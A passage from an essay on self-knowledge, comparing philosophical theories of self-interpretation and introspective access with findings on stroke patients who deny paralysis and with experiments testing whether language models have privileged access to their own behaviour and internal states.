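FG saw at once that the man in another patient's film could not move, yet he kept claiming that he could lift his own leg. Results like this suggest that people have no special inside view of themselves and learn about themselves as they learn about others, by interpreting evidence. Several philosophers and psychologists hold this view, mostly for reasons unrelated to stroke. The third-person advantage supports it less than one might expect, partly because the errors concern things like a paralysed arm or a wrong sum, which are not states of mind.

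### Learning about oneself from one's behaviour

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued against Descartes's view that people cannot be wrong about their own current thoughts. He held that people find out about themselves by much the same methods as they find out about others. A person has more material in her own case, because she is present at everything she does, but Ryle did not think this always made her the better judge. For example, a man's friends may notice that he is jealous before he does.

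The psychologist Daryl Bem used a similar idea to explain a 1959 experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith paid students $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. Festinger thought that lying for so little money made them uncomfortable, and that they eased this discomfort, which he called dissonance, by changing their opinion. Bem described one of the students to people who had not taken part, and they also guessed that he had enjoyed the task more if he had been paid $1. They knew nothing of his feelings, so Bem suggested that the students had also inferred their opinions from their own behaviour. The match shows that the students could have reached their ratings from their behaviour alone, though they may not have done so.

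Bem wrote in 1972 that people are in an outside observer's position to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Psychology Fanatic's *Self-Perception Theory*). Greenwald (1975) explains how this limit separates Bem's theory from Festinger's. If researchers remind people of their original opinion before asking for it again, Bem's theory predicts that they will change it less, because they have a clear internal cue, while Festinger's predicts that they will change it more, because the reminder sharpens the conflict.

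A paralysed arm without feeling provides hardly any internal cues, so on Bem's theory a patient should judge it about as well as an observer does. The theory does not explain why a patient who can see the arm does worse.

In 1993 the psychologist Alison Gopnik used evidence from children to argue that self-knowledge is a form of self-interpretation. A three-year-old who opens a sweet box and finds pencils will often say that another child, who has not looked inside, will expect pencils, and that she herself had expected pencils. Gopnik concluded that children work out their own beliefs and other people's in the same way, and that adults are so practised at it that their self-knowledge feels direct. But a child who had forgotten what she used to think would also say that she had expected pencils. Peter Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, agrees with much of Gopnik's conclusion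 but argues that evidence from childhood cannot settle the question.

### Carruthers's interpretive theory

The philosopher Carruthers developed the most detailed version of the view in that paper and in a book, *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people use a single faculty to work out what others think and what they themselves think, and that it has access only to what the senses and the imagination supply. For other people, that means their speech, behaviour and circumstances. For oneself, it also includes bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech. A woman who hears herself think "I must ring the dentist" interprets this as an intention to ring the dentist, much as she would if a friend had said it on the telephone.

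Carruthers accepts that people can introspect what they see, feel and imagine, but denies that they have direct access to their beliefs, decisions and desires.

The main evidence in Carruthers (2011), *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, is a pattern of mistakes. In the experiments it describes, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some believe they had little choice, and others sign a statement that they agreed freely. Afterwards, only those who think they chose freely report weaker opposition, or even support. Their arguments are typically no better than the other group's, so they have probably not argued themselves into a new opinion.

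Carruthers thinks that these students feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful, and that saying they don't much mind higher fees makes them feel better. They then hear themselves say so and conclude that they believe it. They use whichever way of feeling better the questionnaire offers first, so if it begins by asking how important the issue is, they call it unimportant and then report their opposition unchanged. Carruthers argues that if the students had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying and would feel worse.

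The philosopher Dominic Murphy replied that the students may really have changed their minds, for a bad reason, and then reported the new belief correctly while being wrong about why they held it. Carruthers answered that nobody has described a mechanism that would form a new belief only when someone is asked about it. Jordi Fernández objected that feeling bad about one's own essay would not distort a judgement about a stranger's beliefs, so people may judge their own beliefs and other people's differently. Carruthers replied that the feeling affects only what the students say, and that they then interpret their own words as they would anyone else's.

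Murphy's distinction is​ important for the evidence on bias too.

Pronin's students were right that they found the test valid but wrong about why. Such evidence shows that people are often wrong about the causes of their opinions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they know what their opinions are.

### Accounts that keep a special route

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2003) proposed that the mind has a separate mechanism for monitoring itself, which takes a stored belief and puts "I believe that" in front of it. Alvin Goldman (2006) compared self-knowledge to perception. He proposed that people detect their own mental states inwardly, and understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation and detecting the mental states that result.

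Alex Byrne and Richard Moran explain self-knowledge without positing an inner detector. Both start from Gareth Evans's remark that someone who is asked whether she expects a third world war will think about world politics, not about herself. Byrne (2018) turns this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule gives a true answer even when p is false, because someone who wrongly concludes that it will rain still believes that it will rain. Moran (2001) stresses that a person settles whether she believes something by making up her mind about it. If she could learn her beliefs only from evidence, as a stranger would, they would hardly be her own.

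| Account | How a woman knows that she believes it will rain |
|---|---|
| Self-interpretation (Carruthers) | She hears herself say or think "I'd better take an umbrella" and interprets it |
| Inner monitoring (Nichols and Stich, Goldman) | A mechanism in her mind detects the belief |
| Looking outward (Byrne) | She looks at the clouds, concludes that it will rain, and infers that she believes it |
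| Making up her mind (Moran) | She weighs the reasons to expect rain, and her conclusion is her belief |

Carruthers granted part of what Byrne and Moran claim. Fernández pointed out that he knows he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, although he has never done anything that reveals this belief. Carruthers agreed that Fernández could say so just by consulting his memory about Jupiter, but maintained that knowledge of the belief comes afterwards, when Fernández hears and interprets his own answer.

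Defenders of inner monitoring accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, so they can explain the mistakes that Carruthers cites. He objects that they cannot predict when people will monitor and when they will interpret. Georges Rey, who defends a version of inner access, replies that the mistakes may be lapses of attention. He suggests that the brain tags its thoughts by type, as a computer tags files with ".doc" or ".jpg". On his account, people can overlook these tags, just as they can miss an object in plain sight without being blind. Rey also asks how somebody lying awake could work out that she resents a neighbour if her only evidence were an aching leg, an advertising jingle and images of Paris. Carruthers answers that people can hear fear or doubt in a friend's words over the telephone, with little else to go on.

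### The argument from the third-person advantage

The findings on patients and models might seem to support self-interpretation as follows:

1. Some patients judge a paralysis, and some models judge an error, more accurately when it appears to be someone else's.
2. They judge someone else's case by interpreting evidence.
3. If they had direct access to their own case, they would judge it at least as accurately as someone else's.
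4. So they have no direct access to their own case.
5. So they can know their own minds only by interpreting evidence.

Premise 1 holds for a minority of patients and for models under some conditions, and few people would dispute premise 2. The argument fails at premise 3, because direct access can make a judgement worse. It fails again between steps 4 and 5, where it moves from claims about arms and arithmetic to claims about minds.

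### Paralysis and wrong sums are not states of mind

A patient who is wrong about his arm may still be right about all his own mental states. The table shows how Mr Ward, the invented patient, might answer four questions after he has tried to clap.

| Question | What it is about | Answer | Is he right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you move your left arm? | His body | Yes | No |
| Do you believe that you can move it? | His belief | Yes | Yes |
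| Did you try to move it just now? | His intention | Yes | Yes |
| Did it feel as if it moved? | His experience | Yes | Probably |

Garbarini's experiment supports the answer about intention, because her patients' attempts to draw circles with the paralysed hand distorted the lines they drew with the other hand. On the motor-prediction account, Mr Ward may also have felt the movement he expected. Even Carruthers, who allows that people can introspect their sensations, could accept that Mr Ward reports this feeling correctly.

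A perfect inner monitor would not help Mr Ward, because it would accurately report a false belief. Byrne's rule would not help either. Asked whether he believes his arm works, Mr Ward would think about the arm, wrongly conclude that it works, and truthfully answer yes. Likewise, a model that leaves "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected has made a mistake about arithmetic, which is not evidence about its access to its own states.

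Besharati's story tests come closer to testing knowledge of mental states, but the two kinds of story gave opposite results. With everyday stories, patients with anosognosia did better when one character was "you" than when all were strangers. With stories about people who had lost the use of their left side, they did better when the character was a named person than when it was "you". In the paralysis stories, patients had to imagine their reaction to a condition they denied having, which is different from reporting a current thought.

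### How an inside view can mislead

Suppose a car's fuel gauge is stuck at "full". The driver and a passenger both know how far they have driven since the last petrol station, but only the driver can see the gauge. The passenger estimates from the distance that the tank is nearly empty, while the driver trusts the gauge and runs out of petrol. The driver had all the passenger's information plus the gauge reading, and would have judged better with the gauge covered.

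On the motor-prediction account, the sensation that a patient expects from his arm misleads him about whether it moved. This expectation has no influence when he is asked about the examiner's arm, or when he watches a film without trying to move. An outside view can also remove other biases, such as loyalty to an answer labelled as one's own. The improvement therefore does not show that the person had no inside view, since the inside view may have caused the error.

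If anything, this pattern fits the monitoring theory better. If people have a separate mechanism for knowing themselves, a stroke could damage it and spare their judgement of others. If they use one faculty for both, damage to it should impair both. Four of the 11 patients whom Moro interviewed were unaware only of their own paralysis, as might happen if a separate mechanism were damaged, while the other seven fit either theory. This doesn't settle the matter, since the patients were judging limbs. But anyone who treats unawareness of paralysis as a failure of self-knowledge would have to count those four patients as evidence against self-interpretation.

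### Information that patients had and did not use

Mr Ward drew on information about his own left arm when he rated the examiner's clapping at 0. This might seem like a failure to know his own mind, because he appears to believe he is paralysed while sincerely denying it.

It is harder to say whether the patient believes that he is paralysed. His brain may store the information without his having formed a belief about himself, in which case he has no hidden belief to report. He may also hold two conflicting beliefs and report one of them accurately. He has misreported his mind only if he believes that he is paralysed and does not believe that he can clap.

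Patients' actions provide some evidence of what they believe. Ramachandran's patients almost always chose the two-handed task, so they were acting on the belief they stated. Patients who deny the paralysis but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb are better candidates for a hidden belief. Rey's comparison with inattention applies even to them, since a person can have access to information without attending to it. The split answers show that some patients can use the information when a question directs them to it.

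### Why one's own case would be worse

If people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use on others, and also have inner speech and bodily feelings as evidence, they should judge themselves at least as well as they judge others. Carruthers's theory predicts that people will misjudge themselves whenever the same cues would mislead them about somebody else. He considers it an open question whether people judge their own attitudes or other people's more accurately. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, cites the philosopher Krista Lawlor, who argues that people's attributions of attitudes to themselves are less accurate than the attributions others make about them, and do not match what they do later.

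To explain a worse result at home, a defender of self-interpretation has to add something that operates only there. Carruthers suggests a pair of built-in rules:

- If someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it.
- If she thinks she is not in it, she is not.

The rules are useful shortcuts, but they leave people no room to doubt their interpretations of themselves. When a friend says "Fine, do what you like", a listener may wonder whether she is angry. A person who says the same words herself accepts her first interpretation without checking it. If people at first misread 20 of every 100 remarks, whether their own or a friend's, and a second look corrects half of these mistakes, they will end up wrong about 10 of the friend's remarks and 20 of their own.

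The rules would explain why people are slow to suspect that they have misread their own attitudes, but not anosognosia, because they do not include an inference from "I think I moved my arm" to "I moved my arm."

A wish to think well of oneself would also affect only judgments about oneself. *Mentalization, attachment, and subjective identity* argues that the studies of mistaken self-attribution on which Carruthers relies can hardly be separated from people's efforts to maintain a positive self-image. This could explain at most part of patients' unawareness of their own paralysis, since some also fail to see paralysis in a stranger.

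Even if people had an inner monitor that detected their beliefs directly, they might still treat its results as beyond doubt and prefer flattering answers. So the gap between judging oneself and judging others, where it exists, is not evidence for Carruthers's view over his rivals'.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

Researchers can give an outside observer the same evidence as a language model and compare their reports about the model, which philosophers can only imagine doing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access with the example of hunger. A person knows that she is hungry without watching her behaviour, while everyone else has to watch her or ask. Similarly, a model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report the fact better than another model that sees the same text.

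Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models could predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A typical question gave a number sequence and asked whether the model's next number would be even or odd. The researchers then gave the model the sequence in a separate session and compared the number it produced with its prediction. Models could not write out any reasoning before predicting.

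Without training on the task, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of material, Llama predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions changed too, without new examples of the behaviour it now had to predict. The method failed on longer outputs such as stories.

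Other tests found no such advantage. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes experiments on temperature, the setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared a model's report of its own temperature with the guesses of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. The model did no better than the others, so it had probably judged from the style of the sentence, as anyone could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds a study in which models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. The survey calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies without special training, though success does not carry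 over easily between tasks.

Models can sometimes appear to introspect without using information about their internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines a study in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the representation of the input text, before the model had processed it, matched or beat the models. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the data so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

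Singh and colleagues also examined concept injection, a form of steering. In 2025, Lindsey added the direction for a concept to the activations of Claude models, which could sometimes report that something had interfered with them. But a model that notices only that its state is unusual would give the same report. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without editing its activations. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when instructed to tell the two situations apart.

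In a third-person test in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models read a conversation with a fictional model and had to say whether someone had injected a thought into that model. The text contained no evidence either way. When the researchers steered the answering models, they reported an injection in the fictional model, at many layers about as often as they reported one in themselves. They seem to have detected a real disturbance in their own processing and attributed it to whichever model the question was about.

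Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access would not amount to introspection in the strong sense. Every judgement a model makes depends on its activations, and nobody thinks that a model introspects when it decides whether a film review is positive. For strong introspection, they require the model to represent its own states as states, such as the fact that it guessed an answer, and they conclude that current evidence does not show this. Their criticism applies to the claim that models have an inner monitor, and they note that a model could more easily meet the looser standard of self-interpretation.

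### Predicting one's answer and missing its error

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its behaviour by self-simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then reporting a property of that answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes such results to the model's access to its own learned abstractions, and finds no evidence in them that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

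A model that predicts its own answers by simulating itself would repeat its errors. Suppose a model wrongly answers 7 × 8 with 54. Asked whether its answer would be even or odd, it computes 54 and correctly predicts "even". Asked whether 54 is the right answer, it computes 54 again and answers yes. Repeating the computation makes it good at predicting its own answer but unable to detect the error. An outside model that gets 56 would be worse at predicting the first model's answer but better at checking it.

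The advantage in Binder's test also comes from the model's weights. A copy in a fresh session has the same weights, so it could predict the original's answer just as well and would tend to make the same mistakes when checking it.

Self-simulation does not explain the blind spot, because the model has the knowledge to correct the error. Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment by asking a model whether it would correct "1 + 1 = 3" if the sum appeared in its own turn. If the model accurately predicted that it would not, it would know about its blind spot and still have it.

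A patient with anosognosia might do well on a version of Binder's test. If a nurse asks what he will tell the next doctor who asks about his left arm, he can answer "that it works", and his prediction will be right. But the nurse could predict the same thing, because she has heard him say it all week. To test whether he has privileged access, she would have to ask about something she had not yet heard him discuss, such as whether he thinks he could row a boat.
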